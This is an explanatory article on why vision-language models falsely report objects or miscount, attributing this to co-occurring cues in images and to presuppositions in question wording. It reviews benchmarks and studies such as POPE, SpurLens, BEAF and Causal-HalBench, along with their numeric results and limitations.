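# Spurious correlations in vision-language models' answers about what is present and how many: causes, detection and correction

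## How a vision-language model answers a question about an image, and what can mislead it

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all work this way, and people use them to describe photographs, read documents and count things. Their answers are often right, but a persistent kind of mistake is to report something that is not in the image, or to give a number that fits the usual scene better than the one shown. Many researchers attribute such mistakes to spurious correlations, which arise when two things appear together so often in the training data that the model learns to use one as a sign of the other.

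A user uploads a photograph of a beach with six surfboards standing upright in the sand and no people, and asks, "How many people are there?" The right answer is zero, but a model may answer "two".

### From pixels to a word

Most VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) described this design in the models of its time, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes it in a widely used open model from Alibaba.

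The vision encoder turns the photograph into vectors, which are lists of numbers. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Its encoder divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 × 14 pixels and turns each patch into a vector. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches then shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 vectors, called visual tokens, for the whole beach. Each token covers a square of 56 × 56 pixels, and a surfer far out on the water might fill one corner of it.

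Inside the encoder, every patch vector takes in information from the others. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains that the finished visual tokens therefore carry both local detail and the structure of the whole image. For example, the token for a stretch of bare sand can contain information about the surfboards next to it.

The connecting network converts the visual tokens into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then reads one long sequence, visual tokens and question together, and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that could come next. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, write the rule out. With v for the visual tokens, x for the question and y₀, y₁, … for the words of the answer:

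P(y₀, …, yₙ | v, x) = P(y₀ | v, x) × P(y₁ | v, x, y₀) × … × P(yₙ | v, x, y₀, …, yₙ₋₁)

In the beach example, the answer depends almost entirely on the first factor. The model assigns probabilities to "zero", "one", "two" and so on, then usually either produces the most likely word or draws one at random according to those probabilities. No separate step finds the people and counts them. A model that writes out its reasoning first may list what is in the picture, but it produces that list word by word in the same way.

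Training sets the probabilities. Qwen3-VL's developers first trained the connecting network alone, mostly on images with captions, and then trained all three parts together on about a trillion tokens of mixed material. Such training rewards the model for giving the correct text a high probability, whether it predicts the word "people" from the pixels that show people or from the surfboards beside them.

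Some newer models drop the encoder and feed image patches almost directly into the language model, but they are still the exception (Chen, Ni and colleagues, *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, 2026). Kimi K3, a large Chinese model of 2026, still has a separate encoder, with 27 layers and about 0.4 billion parameters according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026). Dropping the encoder would not remove the problem described here, since an encoder-free model also learns by predicting text.

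### Spurious cues, hallucinations and priors

A correlation is spurious when two things go together in the data although neither makes the other true. Surfboards and people often appear in the same photographs because people carry surfboards to beaches. But a photograph can show a surfboard without a person, so the surfboard is a spurious cue for people.

*Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents this as a causal diagram, where X is the image, Y is the answer, and C is the tendency of certain objects to occur together in the training data. A good answer depends on what X shows. But C affects the image, because photographs with surfboards tend to have people in them, and it also affects the answer, because the model has learned the same pattern in training. Statisticians call such a common influence a confounder. It creates a second path, X ← C → Y, through which the image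 and answer agree most of the time even if the model has made little use of the relevant part of the image.

Object hallucination means reporting an object that is not in the image. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) gave the fault this name in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, a study of programs that wrote captions. They suspected two main causes, mistaking one thing for another and relying on a language prior, which is the answer a model would favour from the words alone.

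One example of a language prior is the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a photograph of a meal with no fork in it. A model that used only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. A model that used only the preceding words of the caption predicted a fork, a spoon or a bowl. The fork was much more likely given the caption's wording than given the photograph.

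Both kinds of influence can affect an answer about the beach photograph at once. The surfboards are a cue in the image, and the question is a cue in the words, since people seldom ask for a count of something that is not there. Painting out the surfboards would weaken only the first influence. *To See or To Please* (2026) describes a common symptom of language priors: answers often stay the same when the researcher removes the image. Removing the image is a useful check for the influence of the words, but it cannot detect the influence of the surfboards, because it removes them too.

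### Three errors that look alike

Suppose the model is shown the same beach on three other days. On the first, two surfers sit on their boards a long way out, and the model misses them and answers "zero". On the second, seven people stand in a tight group, and the model miscounts them and answers "six", although it can describe the group well. On the third, the beach is empty of people again, and the model answers "two", the number of people usually seen with surfboards.

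*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) uses "Object Blindness" for missing a prominent object. It classes a wrong count of a correctly recognised object as "Semantic Drift", along with wrong colours and actions. "Prior Bias" is a plausible answer based on the usual scene, regardless of what the image shows. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) similarly uses "counting hallucination" only for a failure to enumerate objects that the model has detected.

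A wrong count alone does not show what caused the error. If three people are on the beach and the model answers "two", it may have overlooked one of them, lost count, or given the number that most often goes with surfboards. Erol's rule is to label each failure by the fault that, if corrected alone, would make the answer right. The rule is sensible but hard to apply. Erol's two automatic judges, a keyword program and the language model GPT-4o, were given only the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, not the image. The keyword program also put every question with a counting word into a separate category, so it could not sort counting errors by cause.

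Further questions help more. *See, Think, Use* (2026) uses two extra questions per item to trace each answer to a failure of seeing, thinking or using what was seen. The distinction matters in practice because a sharper photograph may correct the answer about the distant surfers but is unlikely to help with the empty beach, where the image was already sharp.

A model may report a person on an empty beach because something there, such as a wetsuit on a fence, looks like one. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) reports an existing distinction between language hallucination, where strong priors override the visual evidence, and visual illusion, where perception itself fails, as with the wetsuit. A single answer of "two" is therefore very weak evidence that surfboards caused the error, and showing that they did requires a comparison.

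### Four kinds of image

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing What's Not There*, sort images for the comparison by whether they contain the object and whether they contain the cue. In their example, the object is a fire hydrant and the cue is a road. For people and surfboards, the four kinds of image are those with both, those with only a person, those with only a surfboard, and those with neither.

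| | Surfboards | No surfboards |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | "Yes" is correct, whether the model used the people or the surfboards | "Yes" is correct, but a model that relies on surfboards may miss the people |
| **No people** | "Yes" is false, and the surfboards may have prompted it | "Yes" is false, and surfboards cannot be the reason |

Only the bottom row can reveal a false report of people, for the plain reason that a report of people is true everywhere in the top row. A model that answered "yes" to everything would look perfect there. Hosseini and colleagues therefore define the hallucination rate on the bottom row only, as the share of "yes" answers among images without the object. (For the question "how many?", any number above zero counts as a "yes".)

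The two cells of the bottom row do different work. The one without surfboards gives the ordinary rate of false alarms, wetsuits included. Subtracting it from the rate in the other cell gives the spuriosity gap:

gap = P("yes" | no people, surfboards) − P("yes" | no people, no surfboards)

If a model reported people in 30 of 100 images of empty beaches with surfboards and in 5 of 100 images with neither people nor surfboards (invented figures), the gap would be 25 percentage points. Hosseini and colleagues asked each question in three wordings and averaged the results, so that the phrasing would not skew them. The gap in the top row measures how much better a model recognises an object when the things that usually appear with it are also in the image.

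Photographs with surfboards also tend to have sea, sand and sky, and any of these could be the cue the model uses. To separate these cues, Xu and colleagues edit one object in a photograph and keep the rest unchanged, though the editing may leave marks of its own.

### Why the guess pays

Training can produce this error. Suppose that 1,000 training images contain surfboards, and that 900 of these also contain people. A model that answers "at least one person" whenever it detects a surfboard is right on those 900 images, so its accuracy is 90%. But it is wrong on all 100 images without people, so its hallucination rate on those images is 100%. A test with the same mix of images would show only the 90% accuracy.

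Real models also use the rest of the picture. Suppose a model starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of people and combines them correctly with that further evidence. If the photograph is dim and grainy, and a view like this one is four times as likely when nobody is there as when people are, the odds become 9 to 4 and the probability of people is still 9/13, about 69%. If the photograph is clear, and such a view is fifty times as likely when nobody is there, the odds drop to 9 to 50 and the probability to about 15%.

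Relying on a cue can therefore be reasonable. For the grainy picture, "people" is the most likely answer, provided that new images resemble the training images. The reliance becomes a fault if the model still reports people in the clear picture, or if someone uses the model on images where surfboards and people appear together less often than in training, such as those in a surfboard shop's catalogue.

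### The yes/no test

The standard early test for false reports of presence is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li and colleagues published in May 2023. Before it, researchers mostly scored captions. CHAIR, a measure by Rohrbach and colleagues, is the fraction of the objects mentioned in a caption that are hallucinated. But a VLM's CHAIR score changed with the length of its captions and the wording of the instruction, and computing it required a program to match words in the caption to objects. In POPE, the VLM instead answers short yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a person in the image?"

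Li and colleagues drew 500 photographs from COCO, a public collection in which annotators had marked 80 kinds of everyday object. The test has six questions about each photograph, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. It has three versions, which differ only in the absent objects. The random version uses objects chosen by chance, the popular version uses those that are most frequent in the whole collection, and the adversarial version uses those that most often appear with the objects in the photograph. For a photograph of surfboards on an empty beach, a person would be an obvious adversarial choice.

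Each version thus has 3,000 questions, half with the answer "yes". A model that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 50% but an F1 score, the main measure in POPE, of about 67%. F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct, here 50%) with recall (the share of present objects that the model reports, here 100%), which gives 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5. The share of "yes" answers should therefore be reported with the F1 score.

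POPE does not test counting, which Li and colleagues left to future work, and results on presence may not carry over to it. In the grainy beach example, the model gave a probability of 69% that people were present, so it would answer "yes" if asked whether there is a person. If asked how many there are, it might divide that 69% into 25% for "one", 22% for "two" and the rest for larger numbers, which would make "zero" the most likely single answer at 31%. The wording of the question could easily lower the probability of "zero" again.

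POPE's labels are another weakness, because it treats an object as absent if the COCO annotators did not mark it, and they missed some objects. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 photographs. Of the questions with the official answer "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those with the answer "no". The wrong "no" labels included cases where the annotators had missed people in the background or behind glass, and a model that correctly reported such a person would have been marked as hallucinating. Correcting the labels also changed the ranking of the 17 models tested. InternVL2.5-26B, an open model from late 2024, fell from first place to tenth on the average F1 score. Many of the models already answered more than 90% of both kinds of question correctly, so the test has little room to distinguish between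 good models.

POPE's most serious limit for studying spurious cues is that, as Xu and colleagues point out, it varies the questions but not the images. Switching from a random question to an adversarial one may change the object from a toaster to a person, and people differ from toasters in size, frequency and how easily other shapes can be mistaken for them. More false reports on the adversarial questions would therefore be consistent with the idea that surfboards lead the model to report people, but would not establish it. Establishing it requires asking the same question about two photographs, one with the surfboards and one without.

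## False reports of presence caused by objects that usually appear together

Researchers need to know which cue to test before they can compare a model's answers with and without it. A surfboard is an obvious cue for a person, but few would guess that a curb is a cue for a bus. Hosseini and colleagues give an example in which Qwen2-VL, an open model that Alibaba released in 2024, recognised a bus in a photograph with a curb but missed one in a photograph without a curb. They found the cue with SpurLens, a program that proposes cues for an object, sorts photographs by each cue and measures how the model's answers differ.

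### How SpurLens works

For an object such as a fire hydrant, SpurLens first prompts GPT-4 to list 32 things that often appear in photographs of it. It then uses further prompts to remove anything that can't exist without a hydrant, is part of one, or looks like one, along with anything a detector can't find, such as "sunlight".

In the second step, SpurLens ranks the photographs separately for each cue. OWLv2, a detector that looks for any object named in words, searches every photograph for every cue and gives each match a confidence between 0 and 1. A photograph's score for a cue such as "road" is the highest confidence among its matches, or zero if there are none. SpurLens keeps the K highest-scoring and K lowest-scoring photographs for each cue, where K is usually 50 or 100.

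The model under test then answers three yes-or-no questions about each of these photographs, such as "Do you see a fire hydrant in the image?" Let a(I) be the share of "yes" answers for photograph I, which can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. SpurLens computes:

rate with the cue = (1/K) × Σ a(I), summed over the K highest-scoring photographs

rate without the cue = (1/K) × Σ a(I), summed over the K lowest-scoring photographs

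spuriosity gap = rate with the cue − rate without the cue

The two rates estimate perception accuracy, PA = P("yes" | object present), when all the photographs contain a hydrant, and the hallucination rate, HR = P("yes" | object absent), when none do. SpurLens repeats the calculation for every cue on the list and reports the one with the largest gap between the two rates.

The detector is also a trained model, so it might make the same associations as the model under test. Hosseini and colleagues had people check its output for 45 kinds of object. The checkers agreed with the detector about the cue in roughly 93% of the COCO photographs and 89% of those from ImageNet, a collection sorted by main object. Using human labels instead of the detector's rankings for 20 object-cue pairs gave nearly the same gaps (a correlation of 0.988). The program can find only cues that GPT-4 lists. *SPELUNKA*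 (2026) tries to overcome this limit by searching for associations that nobody has named in advance.

### How large the effect is

The first results, from 2025, cover four models released in 2024. These are the hallucination rates, averaged over the kinds of object, each with its strongest cue:

| Model | COCO, with cue | COCO, without cue | ImageNet subset, with cue | ImageNet subset, without cue |
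|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 11.7% | 1.6% | 11.1% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.2 | 16.1% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 20.4% | 2.8% | 18.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.8% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 0.3% |

Hosseini and colleagues summarise the increase as "over 10x". That holds for the ImageNet subset of 100 kinds of object, but on COCO the ratios are only about five to nine. Ratios are also unstable when the rate without the cue is close to zero, so the gap in percentage points is a safer measure. A later revision of the paper reports a 26-fold increase for GPT-4o-mini, whereas the figures above give at most 15-fold.

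Removing the cue causes the opposite error, where models fail to recognise objects that are present, and on COCO this effect is larger. GPT-4o-mini recognised 87.6% of objects when the cue was present and 69.7% when it was absent (88.0% and 67.6% in the revision). Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse.

Individual objects differ widely from these averages. For Qwen2-VL, a vase raised false reports of a potted plant by 51.7 points, and a notebook raised false reports of a handbag by 43.3 points. No cue raised the model's false reports of an elephant by more than 0.7 points. For LLaVA-v1.6, a wetsuit raised false reports of a surfboard by 16.7 points.

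A yes-or-no question might itself cause the error, so Hosseini and colleagues also had Qwen2-VL describe COCO photographs in detail. The model mentioned the absent object in 8.8% of the photographs with the cue and 1.4% of those without it. The effect therefore does not depend on asking about the object by name.

An average over ordinary photographs would barely show any of this, because most of them do not contain the cue. If β is the share of the object-free photographs that do contain it, the overall rate is

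HR = β × (rate with the cue) + (1 − β) × (rate without the cue).

With Qwen2-VL's COCO figures and a hypothetical β of 5%, the overall rate is about 2.1%, only half a percentage point above the rate without the cue.

### What else could widen the gap

Picking the strongest of many cues inflates the gap, since some cues will show large gaps by chance. To estimate how much, Hosseini and colleagues ranked the photographs at random 16 times and kept the largest gap, just as SpurLens keeps the largest gap among its cues. On COCO, GPT-4o-mini's recognition gap was 20.4 points with real cues and 10.6 with random rankings, and Qwen2-VL's was 15.2 and 8.7. Real cues therefore matter on COCO, but chance could account for a good part of the published gap. On HardImageNet, a set of 15 kinds of object with strong cues, Qwen2-VL's gap was 5.9 points with real cues and 5.3 with random rankings, so almost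 none of it can be attributed to the cues. The researchers calculated this baseline only for recognition, so the inflation in the hallucination figures is unknown.

They did, however, run a test of false reports without selecting cases. For each COCO object, they took photographs that did not contain it and compared those from the same broad category, such as kitchen items, with those from other categories. Qwen2-VL reported the object in 3.1% of the first group and 1.0% of the second, and GPT-4o-mini in 2.6% and 0.5%. Llama-3.2 had the largest gap, 9.6% against 3.1%. The effect still appears, but it is much smaller than in the table above. Some of this reduction is expected, because sharing a broad category is a weaker cue than the single most misleading object.

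COCO's missing labels can make correct answers look like false reports here too. Annotators are more likely to have overlooked a book in a room with a rug than on a street, so a model that correctly reports the book could seem to be misled by the rug. Hosseini and colleagues dropped keyboards, dining tables and sports balls for this reason, but other household objects remain. Whether a plant in a vase counts as a "potted plant" also depends partly on how the term is defined.

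SpurLens has no COCO result for people, so it offers no direct evidence about the beach photograph. The researchers left people out because the class was too broad and too large to process without a lot of computation. Surfboards could plausibly prompt false reports of people, as wetsuits prompt false reports of surfboards, but SpurLens did not test this.

### Removing the object's own pixels

Photographs with roads differ from photographs without them in many ways, and some may contain a shape that resembles a hydrant. Hosseini and colleagues therefore also started from photographs that did contain the object and deleted the patches covering it. They deleted the patches before the vision encoder processed them, because deleting the encoder's output tokens instead would have left traces of the object in neighbouring tokens.

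The models often still reported the deleted object. On COCO, Qwen2-VL reported it in 33.6% of the photographs with the strongest cue and 14.9% of those without it. The figures were 34.1% and 14.9% for Llama-3.2, and 38.6% and 16.5% for LLaVA-v1.6.

Hosseini and colleagues suggest that these rates are so much higher than the earlier ones because the models did not train on images with holes. Another likely reason is that all of these photographs originally contained the object. Even without the strongest cue, the rest of the scene still suits the object, and a shadow or reflection may remain. The outline of the hole could also reveal what was removed. When the researchers blacked out a monkey in one photograph, Qwen2-VL described a floating silhouette, but it reported nothing wrong when they deleted the patches instead. This is a single example, so it only slightly reduces the concern about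 outlines.

Completely black images contain no visual cues. When asked whether COCO objects were present in them, Qwen2-VL still answered "yes" for 5.5% of the objects and Llama-3.2 for 4.0%, while LLaVA-v1.6 never did. The "yes" answers must come from the question or from a general tendency to say "yes".

A further experiment tested whether the association is already in the vision encoder. The researchers averaged Qwen2-VL's patch vectors into one vector per photograph and trained a simple classifier on these vectors for each HardImageNet object. The classifiers recognised objects better when the cue was present, by about 6 points, close to the gap for the full model. However, the gaps for individual objects in the classifiers were only loosely correlated with those in the full model (0.25, or 0.48 by rank). Hosseini and colleagues at first concluded that the encoder was largely responsible,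 but elsewhere in the revised paper they call it "partially responsible".

Even that conclusion may be too strong, because the classifiers were trained on photographs in which howler monkeys mostly sit in trees and could have learned the association from those photographs. The experiment shows that the encoder's vectors contain enough information about the scene to allow this shortcut, as any useful encoder's would. It also measured missed objects rather than false reports of presence.

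### Whether a different prompt helps

The simplest remedy would be to change the prompt. Hosseini and colleagues tried taking the majority answer across three wordings of the question, asking for a description of the image before the answer, and adding an instruction to look for key details and beware of misleading backgrounds. They measured false reports on photographs that contain a cue but not the object, and recognition on HardImageNet photographs that contain the object but little of its usual scene.

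| Prompt | Qwen2-VL, false reports | Qwen2-VL, objects recognised | LLaVA-v1.6, false reports | LLaVA-v1.6, objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 9.5% | 91.9% | 12.5% | 85.2% |
| Majority vote | 8.6% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 86.4% |
| Description first | 4.0% | 82.3% | 5.6% | 72.0% |
| Look for key details | 16.4% | 89.3% | 24.6% | 91.2% |

Asking for a description first more than halved the false reports, but both models then missed many more real objects. This could happen if the model leaves a small object out of its description and then answers consistently with that description. The results were better for Llama-3.2, whose false reports fell from 11.0% to 7.6% while its recognition of real objects hardly changed.

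With the instruction to look for key details, false reports rose in all three models and nearly doubled in LLaVA-v1.6. The prompt also asked for a description of all objects and warned against ignoring real ones, so it is hard to tell which part caused the increase. Naming the misleading cues did not solve the problem either, even when the researchers named the cue that SpurLens had found to be strongest. A prompt leaves the learned association in place, whereas *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries to remove it from the model.

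### Editing one object and keeping the rest

Editing a photograph comes closer to the ideal comparison because the rest of the scene stays the same. *BEAF* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2024) removed objects from 500 COCO photographs by inpainting, which erases an area and fills it with plausible background. People checked the resulting 1,727 photographs for leftovers such as shadows or a cat's tail. The models answered the same questions before and after each edit.

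If an editor removes the apple from an image, a model's answer to "Is there an apple?" should change from "yes" to "no". BEAF calls the share of such pairs of answers in which both are correct "true understanding". It calls the share in which both are the same "stubbornness", and the share in which both are wrong "ignorance". A model that always answers "yes" would score 100% on stubbornness.

BEAF's fourth measure, "indecision", is the most relevant to co-occurrence. It is the share of questions about objects other than the one removed that the model answers correctly for one version of the photograph and incorrectly for the other. If a model stopped reporting people after the surfboards were removed, this measure would include that change. But it would also include changes unrelated to surfboards, and it combines new errors with corrected ones. *HII-DPO* (2026) also removes objects, then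 has models describe the edited scene to see whether they mention objects that only the surroundings suggest.

Causal-HalBench, the test by Xu and colleagues, replaces an object instead of erasing it. Editing sets the content of the image X directly, so that its combination of objects no longer follows C, the co-occurrence pattern in their causal diagram. Statisticians write such an intervention as do(X = x′), where x′ is the edited image. With Q for the question and Y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average causal effect is

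ACE = E[Y | do(X = x′), Q] − E[Y | X, Q],

which is simply the accuracy after the edit minus the accuracy before it.

Given a photograph of a skier, for example, the pipeline chooses an object that often appears with people, here the skis, and then finds possible replacements for the skier that rarely appear with skis, such as a bear. Google's Gemini picks the replacement that best fits the picture and describes the new scene, and the image generator FLUX paints the replacement over the skier. After manual filtering, the test has 757 original photographs, 1,387 edited ones and 9,709 questions.

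Xu and colleagues use three metrics. Contextual object accuracy change (CAC) is the fall in accuracy on the skis, which are still there after the edit. Absent object accuracy change (AAC), the only one of the three that measures false reports of presence, is the rise in accuracy on things that often accompany people but appear in neither version of the photograph, such as a backpack. If the model reported a backpack next to the skier but not next to the bear, the skier had prompted the false report. Counterfactual object hallucination rate (CHR) measures missed objects, despite its name, and is the share of edited photographs in which the model fails to report the bear.

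The table gives the rate of false reports before and after the edit, whose difference is AAC, alongside the other two metrics.

| Model | False reports, original | False reports, edited | CAC (points) | CHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 18.9% | 17.8% | 4.5 | 6.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 5.2% | 5.0% | 3.6 | 14.4% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24.8% | 14.6% | 5.4 | 7.4% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 21.9% | 19.1% | 3.2 | 14.9% |
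| InternVL2.5-8B | 27.6% | 20.5% | 2.8 | 29.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 6.3% | 6.0% | 3.8 | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.8 | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o | 9.0% | 7.5% | 3.6 | 12.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.6% | 12.3% | 8.1 | 21.4% |

Replacing one object removed about two fifths of Kimi-VL's false reports and a quarter of InternVL2.5's. For four of the nine models, the rate changed by half a percentage point or less, which could easily happen by chance with 2,774 such questions. A model that is influenced by cues can also show only a small change if its false-report rate was already low. Qwen2.5-VL made false reports on only 2.4% of the questions before the replacement, so its rate could fall by at most 2.4 points.

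Qwen2.5-VL seems to tend to answer "no" in general. It missed 30% of the accompanying objects in the original photographs, so its 27.3% miss rate for painted-in objects needs no separate explanation. InternVL2.5, by contrast, missed 11.1% of the accompanying objects in the originals but 29.3% of the painted-in ones. Qwen2.5-VL's apparent tendency to answer "no" also disappears when it writes freely. In short descriptions of the same images, it named at least one absent object 44.1% of the time, against 19.3% for LLaVA-OneVision, though longer descriptions could account for some of the difference.

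### Are newer models more susceptible?

Xu and colleagues' comparison of Qwen2.5-VL (2025) with LLaVA-NeXT (2024) gives little support to their suggestion that newer models may be more susceptible to spurious correlations, which they attribute to larger amounts of training data. Qwen2.5-VL has the smaller effect on both CAC and AAC. It does worse only on CHR, and its tendency to answer "no" is enough to explain this. The two models also differ in their encoders, language models and training methods, so even a clear difference in susceptibility would not show that the amount of data caused it.

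Editing artefacts weaken the comparison further. The program paints over an area larger than the skier, which may damage the skis. If a model then misses them, CAC rises for a reason unrelated to co-occurrence. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They discarded poor edits by hand and used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to confirm that the painted area looked more like the new object and less like the old one. That check doesn't show whether the rest of the photograph is as easy to recognise as before. A better control would be to run the editor without changing any object and check whether the answers still change. Causal-HalBench lacks this control, which *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes as a "no-op reconstruction".

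The revised SpurLens paper adds a direct measurement of Qwen3.5-9B, a model released in 2026. Averaging its results for the individual objects gives a gap in false reports of about 16 points on COCO and 6 on the ImageNet subset, compared with about 12 on both for Qwen2-VL. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using their results to compare models, because the program searches for strong cues but isn't guaranteed to find the strongest one for each model.

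Missing labels may also raise the newer model's measured hallucination rate. Two of Qwen3.5's largest COCO gaps are for books in photographs with rugs (68.7 points) and cups in photographs with fruit (64.0 points), and annotators could easily overlook such small objects. A model that detects more of them would then have more correct answers counted as hallucinations.

No published study appears to measure how often the leading commercial models of 2026 falsely report an object with and without a cue in the image. The revised SpurLens paper tests a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, but only on objects that are present. The model recognised a gymnastic horizontal bar 22.7 points more often when a foam pit was in the picture. HalluScope, a test in *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), separates questions about plausible absent objects from questions about random ones, but like POPE it varies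 the question and not the image.

The nearest evidence on commercial models concerns missing parts. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) edited 118 photographs to remove an essential part of an object, such as an aeroplane's engines, and asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. All ten reported the part at least 93% of the time on the unedited photographs. On the edited ones, accuracy ranged from 44.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of Claude's errors were "hard to see" (39.8% of all its answers), whereas Qwen 3.5 Flash answered "clearly visible" 51.7% of the time. These errors are serious, but they may not be as common with separate objects that often appear together, such as a person and a surfboard, because Guo and colleagues argue that a missing part conflicts more strongly with what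 a model has learned.

Recent models do much better on less extreme images. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found very few hallucinated objects in newer models' descriptions of scenes. Guo and colleagues also ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on RH-Bench, an older hallucination test that includes scenes such as a juice stall without cups. Gemini scored 89.8%, compared with 63.3% for the best earlier model.

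## Answers supplied by the question instead of the image

The wording of a question, like surfboards in the image, can lead a model to report people on an empty beach. Some wordings have a stronger effect than others.

### What the wording takes for granted

In linguistics, a presupposition is something that a sentence takes for granted. "What are the people doing?" presupposes that there are people, so no direct answer is right for the empty beach. "How many people are sitting?" suggests that people are in view, whether or not they are sitting, but "none" is still a proper answer. "How many people are there?" allows zero as an answer, but whoever asks it usually has a reason to expect somebody. "Is anyone there?" carries much less of this expectation.

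A small calculation shows how much the wording of the question could matter. Suppose, as before, that the clear photograph is fifty times as likely when the beach is empty as when it is not, and leave the surfboards aside. For "Is anyone there?", a model might start from even odds. The photograph then brings the odds of people to 1 to 50, or a chance of about 2%. If only 2% of the "how many people" questions in training had the answer zero (an invented figure), the model starts those questions from odds of 49 to 1 in favour of people. The same photograph brings the odds to 49 to 50, or a chance of about 49%.

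Training does little to discourage this. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that a model that ignores the image can do almost as well on the usual training objective as one that uses it. With Q for the question, V for the image and A for the answer, the most that a model can gain from the image is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | V, Q),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, measured in bits. If half of all "how many people" questions had the answer zero, finding out from the image whether anyone is there would be worth one bit per question. If only 2% do, it is worth 0.14 bits. The language model also starts with a great deal of training on text, so it can predict answers from words before the visual part has learned much. And the training data never include a question whose image is missing or belongs to something else.

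The same work measured how much the image improved accuracy in each of ten subject areas, and the gains ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image, though this criterion is generous because each extra model adds another chance of a lucky guess.

### "Two" as a safe answer

The pattern goes back to the first large data sets of questions about photographs. In *VQA* (2015), "2" made up 26% of all numerical answers about real photographs, and "yes" made up 59% of answers to yes-or-no questions. The bias was stronger for questions that began with certain words. Goyal, Khot and colleagues reported in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2017) that "2" was the correct answer to 39% of questions beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest or looking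 at the picture, was correct 87% of the time.

The people who wrote the questions were looking at the photographs, so they asked about a clock tower when they could see one. Presumably they also asked "how many" when there was something to count.

Goyal and colleagues tried to remove the advantage of guessing from the question alone by pairing each photograph with a similar one for which the same question had a different answer. Workers saw a question, its answer and 24 similar photographs, and picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer changed. For "How many children are in the bed?", one photograph might show one child and the other might show two. Someone who knew only the question would give the same answer for both photographs and get at least one wrong.

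The winning program of a 2016 competition scored 60.4% on the original questions and 54.2% on the balanced ones. Training it on the full balanced set raised its score on the balanced questions to 59.1%. A program that received only the question scored 48.2% on the original set, four fifths of the winner's score, and 41.4% on the balanced set. Balancing therefore reduced successful guessing from the question alone but did not eliminate it. The workers could not find a suitable second photograph for 22% of the questions.

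One instruction to the workers matters for the empty beach because it required anything the question assumed to be true of the new photograph. A picture without a woman was therefore unacceptable for "What is the woman doing?" A worker who applied this strictly might also have rejected a photograph of an empty bed for the question about children. The balanced set would then make "2" a worse guess relative to "1" but would leave the preference for any positive number over zero largely intact.

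Another approach is to give the training and test sets different mixes of answers. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) did this for each type of question, after noting that models overwhelmingly answered "2" to "how many" questions, whatever the object. Dancette, Cadene and colleagues applied the idea to counting alone in *Overcoming Statistical Shortcuts for Open-ended Visual Counting* (2020). They removed 90% of the questions with even answers from the training set of TallyQA, a large collection of counting questions, and 90% of those with odd answers from the test set. A model that had learned to count should cope with this change better than one that had only learned which numbers are common.

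| Program | Accuracy, same mix as in training | Accuracy, changed mix (simple questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 53.8% | 13.1% |
| Image only | 53.8% | 12.6% |
| Counter | 67.5% | 18.0% |
| RCN | 69.5% | 30.6% |
| SCN (Dancette and colleagues' own) | 54.8% | 48.2% |

Counter and RCN were designed for counting, and both lost more than half their accuracy. SCN gives each region of the image a score between 0 and 1 and adds the scores. It was the weakest of the three on the familiar mix and by far the best on the changed one, so an ordinary test can rank the wrong program first.

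However, the program that received only the image fell just as far as the one that received only the question, so these results do not isolate the effect of the wording. Part of the shortcut must come from how often each number occurs overall or from the scenes themselves. The programs were also all small and trained on a single data set. Today's VLMs learn from far more varied material, so their susceptibility needs to be measured separately.

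### Questions asked with no image at all

The most direct way to measure how much of an answer comes from the question is to leave out the image without telling the model. In the Stanford University study *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions in 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays to licence plates. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time.

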